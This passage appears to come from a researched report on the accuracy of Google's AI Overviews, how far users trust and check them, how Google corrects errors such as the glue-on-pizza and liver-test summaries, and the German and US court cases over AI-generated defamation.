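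The experiment suggests that a search engine gains something by leaving out the summary when the model can't answer the question. Users would then be like the people who got no AI answer, over a third of whom recognised that they didn't know.

### Summaries that give one side

An Overview can also mislead without stating anything false. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results that described benefits, four that described harms and four that were neutral. Some also had an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

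The summaries contained only information from the results below them, yet they moved people's attitudes by nearly 0.4 points on a six-point scale, towards the benefits or harms they described. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle.

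Summaries of benefits more easily swayed people who knew less about the subject. This is a concern for search engines, since people often search because they know little about a subject.

The shift was modest, and the researchers measured it immediately after people saw the page. Participants couldn't click on the results, so the study can't show whether reading a full article would have changed their minds back. But the summary shifted their views even though both sides of the argument were on the same screen.

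### Links, explanations and confidence labels

Links should help people check an answer, but they also make it look more reliable. Li and Aral tested this with 4,927 American adults and nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They took the answers from real AI Overviews and varied what appeared alongside them.

Participants trusted the same text more when it was presented as ordinary search results than when it was labelled as AI. Adding links to the AI version raised trust, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones. Participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answer, so some may have been checking it. But people who reported more trust also clicked more, and they spent less time on the answer, so a click often isn't a sign of doubt.

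Li and Aral also coloured parts of the text orange where the AI's confidence was low and green where it was high. Colouring lowered trust in the answer overall, even when it included green, although orange alone lowered it more. A well-designed label would lower trust in the doubtful parts and raise it in the rest. People also clicked less and spent less time on the coloured answers, so the colours apparently didn't lead them to investigate.

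Google's own explanation of how AI search works had no effect on trust on average. But it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, even though it also described the technology's drawbacks.

These findings don't show whether colouring would improve calibration, because the researchers measured trust in whole answers rather than belief in particular false claims. If a label lowers trust in right and wrong answers equally, people will reject more errors but also more good answers. To find out, a search company would have to test the label on answers it had already checked for accuracy. The label's accuracy would matter too, because a small model with unreliable confidence estimates could colour a mistake green.

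### How many errors go unnoticed in 1,000 searches

Suppose that 1,000 searches each show an Overview. If *e* is the share of Overviews that are wrong, *c* the share that people check and *d* the chance that a check exposes an error, the number of wrong answers that go unnoticed is

1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Let *e* be 9%, the error rate in Oumi's audit, which gives 90 wrong answers. For *c*, take the 28% of searches on which Agarwal and Sen's participants opened an outside site. Treating every such visit as a check is generous, though it leaves out people who check without clicking. Suppose also that half of all checks expose the error. People then catch about 13 wrong answers and miss 77. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

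| Assumption | Wrong answers | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 77 |
| People check only 1% of answers | 90 | 90 |
| People check 56% of answers | 90 | 65 |
| Every check exposes the error | 90 | 65 |
| Overviews are wrong 4.5% of the time | 45 | 39 |
| Overviews are wrong 1.4% of the time | 14 | 12 |

In this example, doubling the amount of checking prevents only 12 or 13 unnoticed errors, while halving the error rate prevents about 39. People catch so few errors that the number they miss depends mostly on how many the search engine makes.

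The formula assumes that people check right and wrong answers equally often. If they were better calibrated, they might check 60% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. They would still make about 280 checks but would miss only 63 errors.

An unnoticed error also doesn't always lead to a false belief, because some readers will ignore the Overview. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. If readers accepted the 77 errors at that rate, 62 of the 1,000 searches would end in a false belief.

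### Whether people check when more is at stake

People may check the answers that matter, such as the dose of a medicine. If so, an average rate of checking makes the danger look greater than it is.

The experiments partly support this, and suggest that people can be more careful when they have a reason. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. When people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, those with money at stake and a reminder before every question asked for the advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. When the advice appeared automatically, having money at stake doubled the share of right answers, from 7% to 14%.

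But they weren't nearly careful enough. Under those payment rules, people who saw the AI's answers would lose between 6 and 7 cents a question on average, while those without them would lose less than one cent. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Shaw and Nave also tried payments, together with feedback after each puzzle, which search users rarely get. They found that wrong advice still reduced accuracy.

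Health matters far more to people than ten cents, so larger stakes could have a much larger effect. Search Engine Journal reports that, in Agarwal and Sen's revised results, Overviews reduced clicks on informational searches but had no measurable effect when people wanted to buy something or reach a particular site. These results don't show whether higher stakes make people check more, because shoppers have to visit the shop anyway and the categories don't separate questions about drugs from questions about films.

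People can take extra care only if they realise the stakes are high. A parent who asks about a bump on a child's head may not know which symptoms are dangerous, and a reassuring Overview could stop them from looking further. Checking may also be harder when the stakes are high. In the medical audit by Agnoli and colleagues, Overviews for high-risk questions were nearly three times as likely to have no citations as those for low-risk ones.

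## Judging what visible mistakes do to trust

A mistake in an AI summary can lower readers' trust only if they notice it or hear about it, and they tend to notice the mistakes that do the least harm. They can see that "Google" has no p in it by looking at the word in the search box, but they can't tell a wrong dose of medicine from a right one by looking at it.

Suppose that 10 summaries in 1,000 contain a silly mistake, such as a misspelled word, and 40 contain a plausible one, such as a wrong date. Readers notice 90% of the silly mistakes and 10% of the plausible ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate an awkward incentive:

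| What the company fixes | Wrong summaries | Mistakes that readers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 13 |
| All the silly mistakes | 40 | 4 |
| Half the plausible mistakes | 30 | 11 |

Fixing the silly mistakes removes a fifth of the errors but more than two-thirds of those that readers notice. A company that used complaints to decide what to fix would fix the spelling first, and its users might then trust the summaries more than the improvement justified.

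### What the surveys ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* provides the most direct evidence on trust in these summaries. It reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 American adults. Of those who had seen AI search summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. One in five found the summaries extremely or very useful, and 52% somewhat useful. Republicans and Democrats trusted them about equally.

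Other surveys ask broader questions. Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, summarised by AI Directory (2026), asked Americans how often they trust AI-generated information. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 American adults how confident they were that information from AI, chatbots or search results is reliable and factual. Someone who trusts ordinary links but not chatbots would have found that question hard to answer.

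The largest survey, by the Reuters Institute (2026), covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its AI questions cover chatbots such as ChatGPT but not AI search summaries, as the host of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) explains. Press Gazette reports the survey's figures on trust. YouGov asked about AI search in a survey of 19 markets, and Americans trusted it least, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (2026).

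| Survey | Subject | More trusting answers | Less trusting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2025 | AI search summaries | 53% at least some trust | 46% not much or none |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | AI-generated information | 21% most or almost all of the time | 76% only some of the time or hardly ever |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Answers from AI chatbots | About 20% worldwide, 6% in the UK | – |
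| YouGov, 2026 | AI search | 28% of Americans | – |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | AI, chatbots or search results | 9% extremely or very confident | 49% not very or not at all confident |

The wording can explain most of the apparent fall from Pew's 53% to AP-NORC's 9% in a year. The 9% leaves out everyone who gave a middling answer. Counting everyone who didn't choose one of the two lowest answers brings AP-NORC's figure to about 51%, close to Pew's. Quinnipiac's figure is also either 21% or 70%, depending on whether people who trust AI "only some of the time" count as trusting it. Trusting it only some of the time is sensible for a source that is often right and sometimes badly wrong.

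Each survey asked a different question, so comparing them can't show whether trust in AI summaries is rising or falling. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) does track opinion of AI in general. It reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to the 40% of 2023. But the share who think AI gives worse medical advice than people do fell by five percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Americans seem to like AI less but not to doubt its medical ability more, which we wouldn't expect if silly mistakes were driving opinion.

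### How far trust falls after an error

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people a mistake in a search summary and then measures how much they trust the next summary. The available experiments use other systems.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the rules, the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth, which would be 45 cents if the tool worked 90% of the time.

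| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value if the tool kept succeeding at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures lowered the bids by only 6 cents, though they lowered the tool's value by 20 cents. People bid too little for the more reliable tool and close to the right amount for the less reliable one. The low bids don't necessarily mean that a single failure put people off, because they may have disliked the risk or doubted that they could write good instructions.

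Half of the participants saw the tool fail on simple diagrams and half on complicated ones. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage, as a misspelled word might. The bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. People's stated expectations of AI fell slightly more after easy failures. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed at something easy. An easy mistake may change what people say about a tool more than what they will pay to use it.

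People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI were an exception. After five failures on easy tasks, they bid about 9 cents less than everyone else. This finding is exploratory and needs to be replicated, but it matters for search engines because AI Overviews reach many people who take no interest in AI.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked chatbot users how hallucinations had affected their trust. For 49% it hadn't changed, for 20% it had fallen a little and for 31% it had fallen significantly. Some people in the last group apparently hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one. Many participants said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about. These are self-reports, though, and the experiments on checking suggest that people are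 less careful than they say.

Trust usually recovers in part. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot was 74.2 after it completed an information-gathering task and 54.1 after it failed one. An apology and a sad face raised it to 61.8, recovering 38% of the loss. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants who heard the robot explain itself trusted it almost as much by the end as they had earlier. Their average score was 7.89, compared with 6.21 for those who got no explanation.

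Who makes the correction also matters. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested a social chatbot called Drew and found that it stayed credible only when it corrected its own mistake. Participants saw the admission as honest and blamed the error on incomplete information. When a web page or another chatbot made the correction, they learned that Drew was wrong but saw no sign that it had improved. Corrections to an Overview usually come from a link further down or a news story. The later Overview that counted no p's in "Google" and mentioned the earlier mistake was closer to Drew's admission, but only people who searched again would have seen it.

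People knew about the errors in all these experiments. A wrong date that nobody notices may not reduce trust. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, access to an AI that was nearly always wrong even made people more confident.

### From counting letters to giving medical advice

After the mistakes of May 2026, the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI can't spell its own name* argued that users who see an AI misspell a simple word will wonder whether it makes similar mistakes about health, money or the law. Many people go further and conclude that they can't trust an AI on medicine if it can't count letters.

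How good this inference is depends on whether the two kinds of error go together. Imagine that half of all search products are careless and half are careful, and that a user doesn't know which kind they have. Careless products get 15% of medical questions wrong and careful ones get 5% wrong, so the user should expect an error rate of 10%. Then the product miscounts the letters in a word. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is careless is now

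*c* / (*c* + *d*)

where *c* is how often careless products miscount and *d* is how often careful ones do. With invented values:

| Link between the two errors | *c* | *d* | Probability that the product is careless | Expected medical error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 10% | 86% | 13.6% |
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 63% | 11.3% |
| None | 40% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

If careless and careful products miscount equally often, a user can't infer anything about a product's medical accuracy from a miscount. Even if miscounting is strongly linked to carelessness, the mistake raises the expected medical error rate by less than four percentage points, and no number of spelling mistakes could raise it above 15%, the rate for careless products.

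The known causes of letter-counting mistakes suggest that they are only weakly linked to other errors in the summaries. A model miscounts letters largely because its input doesn't show them individually or because it gives a number before spelling the word out. Neither problem stops it from copying a dose correctly from a web page. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, the Overviews lost most of their accuracy points on medical questions by leaving things out, which a spelling test can't detect.

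Within a model family, the smaller model usually does worse at both counting letters and recalling facts, so a miscount is slight evidence that a product uses a small model or doesn't let it reason. But Google has already said that Search uses fast models, so another miscount adds little evidence.

The better argument for linking spelling mistakes to medical answers is that Overviews can sound confident even when they are wrong. An Overview that stated a false letter count as firmly as a true one had no working check on that answer, and its tone gave no warning. Overviews have been just as firm when wrong about a cellist's award and a wrestler's death. A misspelled word is therefore a good reason to stop treating a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, including on medical questions. It is a poor way to estimate how many medical answers are wrong, which requires an audit of those answers.

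Correct letter counts wouldn't show that the medical answers in Google's AI Overviews are reliable either, because Google could add a program that counts letters perfectly without changing those answers.

People probably find it natural to infer broader incompetence from a simple mistake because the inference works for other people. We would have good reason to distrust a doctor who couldn't count the letters in "Google". Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people use an AI's right or wrong answer to one question to predict how it will do on others. People generalised in predictable ways, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions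 people chose to give it.

Visible successes can also mislead people, just as visible failures can. The writer at Tom's Guide says that Overviews have often interpreted her mistyped searches correctly. That is impressive, but it is no better a guide to medical accuracy than the missing p's.

### Whether people judge all AI by its cheap versions

Several people who follow AI closely argue that the public underrates it because most people have used only the free versions. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, made an early form of this argument in a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) posted on his blog. Almost everyone in Mollick's audiences said they used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost nobody used GPT-4. He thought making the "bad" AI free hid the reason a minority were so excited. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer made much the same point in February 2026,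 according to SmarterX.

In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, described two groups talking past each other. One group tried a free chatbot or its voice mode and remembers silly mistakes. The other uses the newest models for programming and research, and has watched them restructure entire codebases. Willison (2026) added that many people don't realise ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, since they would expect a spoken AI to be the smartest one.

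These arguments are about ChatGPT. Ray, in *The AI Slop Loop*, comes closest to applying them to search. She reports that only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay for it, and notes that AI Overviews and AI Mode are free too. She worries that free AI products repeat false information, but she doesn't claim that they make people underrate better ones.

The figures make it very likely that most people's experience of AI comes from free products, but they don't show what people conclude from it. A survey could compare the opinions of free and paying users, but people who already think highly of AI are more likely to pay for it.

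There is also some evidence against the claim that silly mistakes have convinced Americans that AI is weak. If they had, Americans should worry less about losing their jobs to it. Gallup found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. People can distrust AI's answers and still believe that it is powerful.

Paying for a chatbot may not help much with the questions people ask a search engine, either. According to The Decoder, progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, because developers can then reward a model for getting it right. Answers to everyday questions are harder to check this way. Karpathy's remarks fit this explanation. In the Tow Center's test of news attribution, paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones.

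An Overview can be a poor guide to the small model behind it. Affectionate phrases had made Overviews seem to flirt, but when Mehta typed the same phrases into the Gemini app, Gemini 3.5 Flash replied politely and without affection. Google may use a different model for those Overviews, but the way it built the feature is a more likely cause of the flirting than the model's size. The flirting is therefore weak evidence that small models are hopeless.

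The best reply to Mollick and Karpathy is that people are right to judge the product they have been given. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, makes a similar point about how little people use chatbots. OpenAI talks about a gap between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans thinks it does this to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet fit what most people want. He argues that a chatbot hasn't changed someone's life if they can't think of a use for it on an average day.

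This reply is correct for someone deciding whether to believe an Overview about a drug, because the abilities of a model that Google doesn't use for that answer are irrelevant. It fails for someone deciding how to vote on AI regulation or whether to train as a programmer. Those decisions depend on what the strongest systems can do, and an Overview's mistake about the number of p's in "Google" would badly mislead anyone who judged those systems by it.

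### Why people use what they say they distrust

Americans have kept using AI while telling pollsters that they distrust it. In February 2026, 60% said they read AI summaries at the top of search results (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026). The same Pew study found that the share who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026), and that 40% of Americans expected AI to harm society (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

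People can read a summary without relying on it, or rely on it only for things like film dates, so this is less contradictory than it looks. They also can't turn Overviews off, so they can read one without deciding to. Some may not count the summaries as AI. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 57% of Americans said they didn't rely on AI tools at all for news and information, although a majority had told Pew that they read AI summaries.

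Opening a chatbot takes more effort than reading a search summary, so using one is stronger evidence of trust. The Reuters Institute found that few people overall trust news from chatbots, but that those who use them for news trust them quite a lot. Good experiences may have built that trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to try them. People who quit after a bad answer would no longer count as users, which would also raise users' average trust.

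For similar reasons, we can't isolate the effect of search errors using polls or usage figures. If one American in ten saw an obvious mistake in an Overview, and 31% of them lost trust (the share who reported a significant loss in the study of chatbot users), the national figure would fall by about three points. AP-NORC's survey has a margin of error of 4.1 points, so two surveys of that size would have to differ by almost six points before we could rule out chance.

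A survey of 5,000 people could probably detect a three-point fall in trust, but it couldn't show whether the spelling mistakes caused it. Google also put an AI-powered search box at the centre of Search that month, and people were worrying about their jobs. Usage is no better a measure of trust, because Google can raise it just by showing more Overviews.

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could use a browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's to show one group only correct summaries, a second group a summary with a misspelled word, and a third group a summary with a wrong date. Afterwards, they could tell half of the third group about the mistake. A week later, they could record how many people in each group open a source before accepting a summary about a medicine. Asking participants what the best AI systems can do would also test Karpathy's claim.

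## Correcting wrong answers and answering for them in court

A provider that learns of a wrong summary can fix that one answer or make a broader change, which will usually affect correct answers too.

| Measure | What it can fix | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one summary | The exact query that someone reported | Staff time for every error |
| Block a class of queries | Every wrong summary in the class | Every correct summary in the class |
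| Drop a kind of source | Jokes, bad forum advice and similar pages | Facts that only those sites have |
| Change the model | Misreadings and gaps in knowledge | $0.0066 more per summary from Flash-Lite to Hydrogen, at list price, and possibly new errors |
| Add a tool | Counts and other exact tasks | Engineering work, and a way to recognise the right queries |
| Change the warning | No errors, though some readers may take more care | Almost nothing |

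Google has used several of these methods. Its character counter is a tool, and Hydrogen was a change of model. A new model affects the most answers, and its effects are the hardest to predict. After Google moved to Gemini 3, Oumi found that more answers were right but that the links supported them less well.

### Glue on pizza

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within weeks people were sharing bizarre answers. These included a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza and a serious reply to the question "How many rocks should I eat?"

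Google traced the pizza advice to a discussion forum and the advice about eating rocks to satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had asked about eating rocks before, and few serious pages discussed it. In both cases the model seems to have repeated its sources, so the sources were the main problem, although a better model might have recognised the jokes.

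Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire in answers, and restricted the use of ordinary users' posts where they could mislead. It also stopped showing AI Overviews for some queries where they weren't helping, and tightened its rules for health queries. It did not list a switch to a larger model among the changes.

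In the same post, Google said that in its own tests the feature was about as accurate as featured snippets, but it gave no error rate for either. It also reported that Overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That isn't an error rate, because the policies cover harmful or obscene content, and a wrong closing time for a museum doesn't break them. The figure also counts each unique query once, whether one person asked it or a million did.

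The limits on forum posts were partial, since Overviews still cited Facebook and Reddit heavily in Oumi's audit nearly two years later. But a complete ban would be a crude remedy, because Oumi's figures suggest that banning Facebook would remove about seven citations from right answers for every one from a wrong answer, assuming both kinds of answer cite the same number of pages.

### Why removing one answer rarely fixes the error

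Google wrote in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. There are too many wrong answers for that. At the 4 million an hour in the earlier example, which used invented error rates, Google would need more than 330,000 reviewers at work at all times if each answer took five minutes. Many of those answers would repeat the same mistake for a popular query, which would reduce the work, but people also ask the same question in different words. Three ways to begin a question, four names for a liver test and five ways to say "normal range" make 60 queries, not counting misspellings.

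The summary may also change each time. LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin regional court judgment, describes Google as generating new text for every query, so answers aren't reliably repeatable. The New York Times found that Overviews could give conflicting answers within seconds, according to JetStream's *AI Advisory*. One token chosen by chance near the start can change everything after it. The related searches may also bring back different pages, or a router may send the query to a different model.

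Because a summary can change from one search to the next, it is hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a false statement appears in one in ten versions of a summary, someone who searches five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it (0.9⁵). Even 20 searches without the error can't rule out an error rate of 13% with 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300.

In May 2024 Google also warned of faked screenshots, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy. It encouraged people to check by running the search themselves, but that test would often make a real mistake look fake.

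### Liver tests

In January 2026 Google removed some AI health summaries after an investigation by The Guardian. Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that one gave false information about liver function tests, which experts called "dangerous" and "alarming". The AI Overviews gave ranges of numbers without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Someone with an abnormal result could have concluded that they were healthy.

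Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) names two queries that lost their Overviews: "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question with "function" in place of "blood". Neither had one when Gizmodo checked two days after the Guardian's report. Slightly reworded queries could still bring up an Overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. This is evidence that the block was narrow, but it doesn't show that the same error survived, because those Overviews may have given better information.

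Google told the Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements. It also said that its sources are reputable and that its own clinicians assess disputed cases, according to UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*.

Google could have blocked Overviews for all medical questions, but it evidently didn't, since Agnoli and colleagues got one for nearly all of theirs in September. About 13% of the Overviews in that audit contained a false or harmful claim that doctors had specifically warned against. If showing no Overview does neither good nor harm, a block is worthwhile when an Overview with such a claim does more than 0.87 / 0.13 ≈ 6.7 times as much harm as an Overview without one does good. That's likely for questions about drug doses and much less likely for a question about what the spleen does. A complete block would also remove the Overviews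 that correctly tell people to seek emergency care.

### The Munich case

People can ask a court to order a correction if an AI summary contains false statements about them. In 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, case 26 O 869/26) held Google directly liable for false statements about two related publishers in its AI Overviews.

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the publishers' online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. According to the Overview, which began with "Yes", the business lured customers into subscriptions, ignored their letters and changed its name to avoid identification. The system had confused the publishers with other companies. The Overview's first source, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, didn't mention the publishers. Six days later, the Overview was worded differently and included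 a new accusation that customers were billed for services after phone calls they couldn't remember.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

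Google made Gemini 3 the default for Overviews in January, so the similar text in February suggests that a newer model didn't correct the mistake on its own. This is weak evidence, because an older model may still have written that text. But the wrong company's page probably caused much of the problem, and a bigger model would have received the same page.

On 28 May the court ruled that the Overviews were Google's own statements, mainly because they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They also organised the material in their own way, answered the question with a "yes" and advised readers what to do. The court held Google responsible for the result because only Google could influence the algorithms behind the Overviews.

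The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations and didn't limit the ban to Germany. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The case was about an injunction, so the publishers received no damages. They also lost on two points, including the claim that they worked with a debt collector. The court didn't consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it to be false.

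Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). In a statement carried by Security Management, Google said that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews were accurate and that the decision wasn't final. Google may well be right about overall accuracy, but that doesn't resolve a complaint about a particular false statement. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

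### Google's defences

Google relied mainly on older German rulings about search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation. It reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that search engines can't check every page they list. According to LG München I, neither reason applies to Overviews, because people can find pages through the ordinary links and Google can compare its own text with the pages behind it. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue over much of the text, because the linked sites had never made those accusations.

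Google also argued that the links show readers where the information comes from, and that people know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The court added that the summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The studies of clicking found that few people open the cited pages, which supports the court's reasoning.

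The warning was hard to find. Readers could click a three-dot symbol to open a box of information about the source, but the court found nothing in the Overviews themselves indicating that they might be unreliable. It therefore didn't have to decide whether a prominent warning would have helped Google. Its reasoning suggests that it wouldn't have helped much, because a warning is mainly an instruction to check the answer.

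Google's other defences mostly failed on the evidence:

- The text had changed. Google had not made a binding promise with a penalty attached, and it couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again. The variability that makes errors hard to reproduce also made it hard for Google to prove that it had fixed them.
- Customers had complained about the publishers online. The reviews described poor service and unfulfilled subscriptions, but not people who had subscribed without knowing it. The court also refused to treat unverified reviews as proof.
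- Liability would make AI in search impossible. Google asserted this at the hearing but offered no evidence.

LG München I accepted that Google could invoke free speech in principle. It gave this interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion at issue, mainly as part of Google's business, and because the opinion rested on false facts. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that the court gave AI statements no free-speech protection.

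The court considered whether Google's duty to check an Overview begins only when someone complains, but it didn't need to decide because the publishers had complained twice. It rejected Google's argument that only obvious violations count.

### Aachen and Berlin

In September a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor and former professor whose name AI Mode had linked to a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes, all of which concerned a different professor. The doctor complained to Google on the day he found out, but Google refused to act, even after a lawyer's letter. The court banned the statements on 24 September, less than four weeks after his first complaint.

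Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of mistake "entity conflation", in which true facts about one person or company produce a false answer about another. Giving the hours of the wrong museum is the same mistake, but it does much less harm.

The Aachen court thought Google could easily have checked the statements, and wrote that Google would have found them false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. Such checks would be cheap even with a large model, because complaints are much rarer than searches. Suppose Gemini 4 Argon reads 50,000 tokens of sources for each complaint and writes 5,000 tokens of analysis. At list prices, that costs 30 cents per complaint, or $300,000 for a million. A model may accept any firm objection, so it should have to find support in the sources before it sides with the complainant. Difficult cases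 would still need a person, which would cost far more.

Four days after the Munich judgment, another court, LG Berlin II, took nearly the opposite view of Overviews. It rejected the claim of a perfume company that had sued because Google's AI listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court held that an attentive user sees an Overview as just a new format for search results, and that Google doesn't present the content as its own.

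The two outcomes are compatible because the Berlin case was about trademarks and competition, and a trademark claim required that Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. But the courts disagree about how readers understand an Overview. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the decisions as two sides of an emerging debate. The Berlin court's statement that Google has no influence on the choice of sources is too strong, because Google limited satire and forum posts in 2024. More narrowly, the court had seen no evidence that Google favoured its advertisers.

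### American suits and regulators

American courts may give more weight to warnings. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit that Mark Walters, a radio host, brought after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview. It alleges that the Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Proof of those cancellations would make it harder for Google to argue that nobody took the text seriously. The case had not reached trial by late 2025. An opinion article in Live Science proposes the Munich approach as a model for American courts. Search engines would have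 broad protection when they list sources, but would owe a duty of care when they give a single authoritative answer.

LG München I found that the EU's AI Act would at most have let the Munich publishers complain to a supervisory authority. It also held that the Digital Services Act, which shields companies that host other people's content, didn't protect Google's own statements.

In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews. This would give publishers more control over their work, but it is not aimed at accuracy, and summaries could get worse if the most reliable sites opted out.

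### What liability encourages

Suppose that a summary has a probability *q* of leading to a legal claim, and that each claim costs the provider *C*. A better model that costs *d* more per summary and prevents a share *r* of the claims pays for itself when

*rqC* > *d*

Using 3.1 Pro instead of Flash-Lite costs about one cent more per summary. If Pro prevented half of the legal claims and each claim cost $20,000, the switch would save money only if more than one summary in a million led to a claim. The rate must be far lower for questions about museum hours, so liability gives Google almost no reason to use a better model for them. Claims might well be more common for searches that combine a name with "scam" or "convicted", and a router could send those to a larger model. But nobody has shown that a larger model would prevent half of these mix-ups.

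Leaving out the summary for such searches costs even less and eliminates the risk, but it could also protect people who deserve the accusation. A real fraudster can complain too, and a provider that has to prove its claims but gains almost nothing from one Overview will be tempted to remove it. Someone who searches for a company's name and "scam" may be about to send it money, and a correct warning at the top of the page would be more useful to them than the ordinary links alone.

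The German cases also protect the people a summary describes, not the people who read it. A summary that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, for example, defames nobody. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an alleged romance fraud in which the FBI says two men took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. An Overview repeated planted false information that flattered one of the men, so he had no reason to sue.

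Fines alone are unlikely to change much. In 2024, Google Search took in €250,000 in less than a minute, on average. A large number of claims, or damages like those Wolf River seeks, would matter more. Until then, the cheapest response is probably to show a more visible warning wherever courts may accept one, and to show fewer summaries about named people and companies in Germany.
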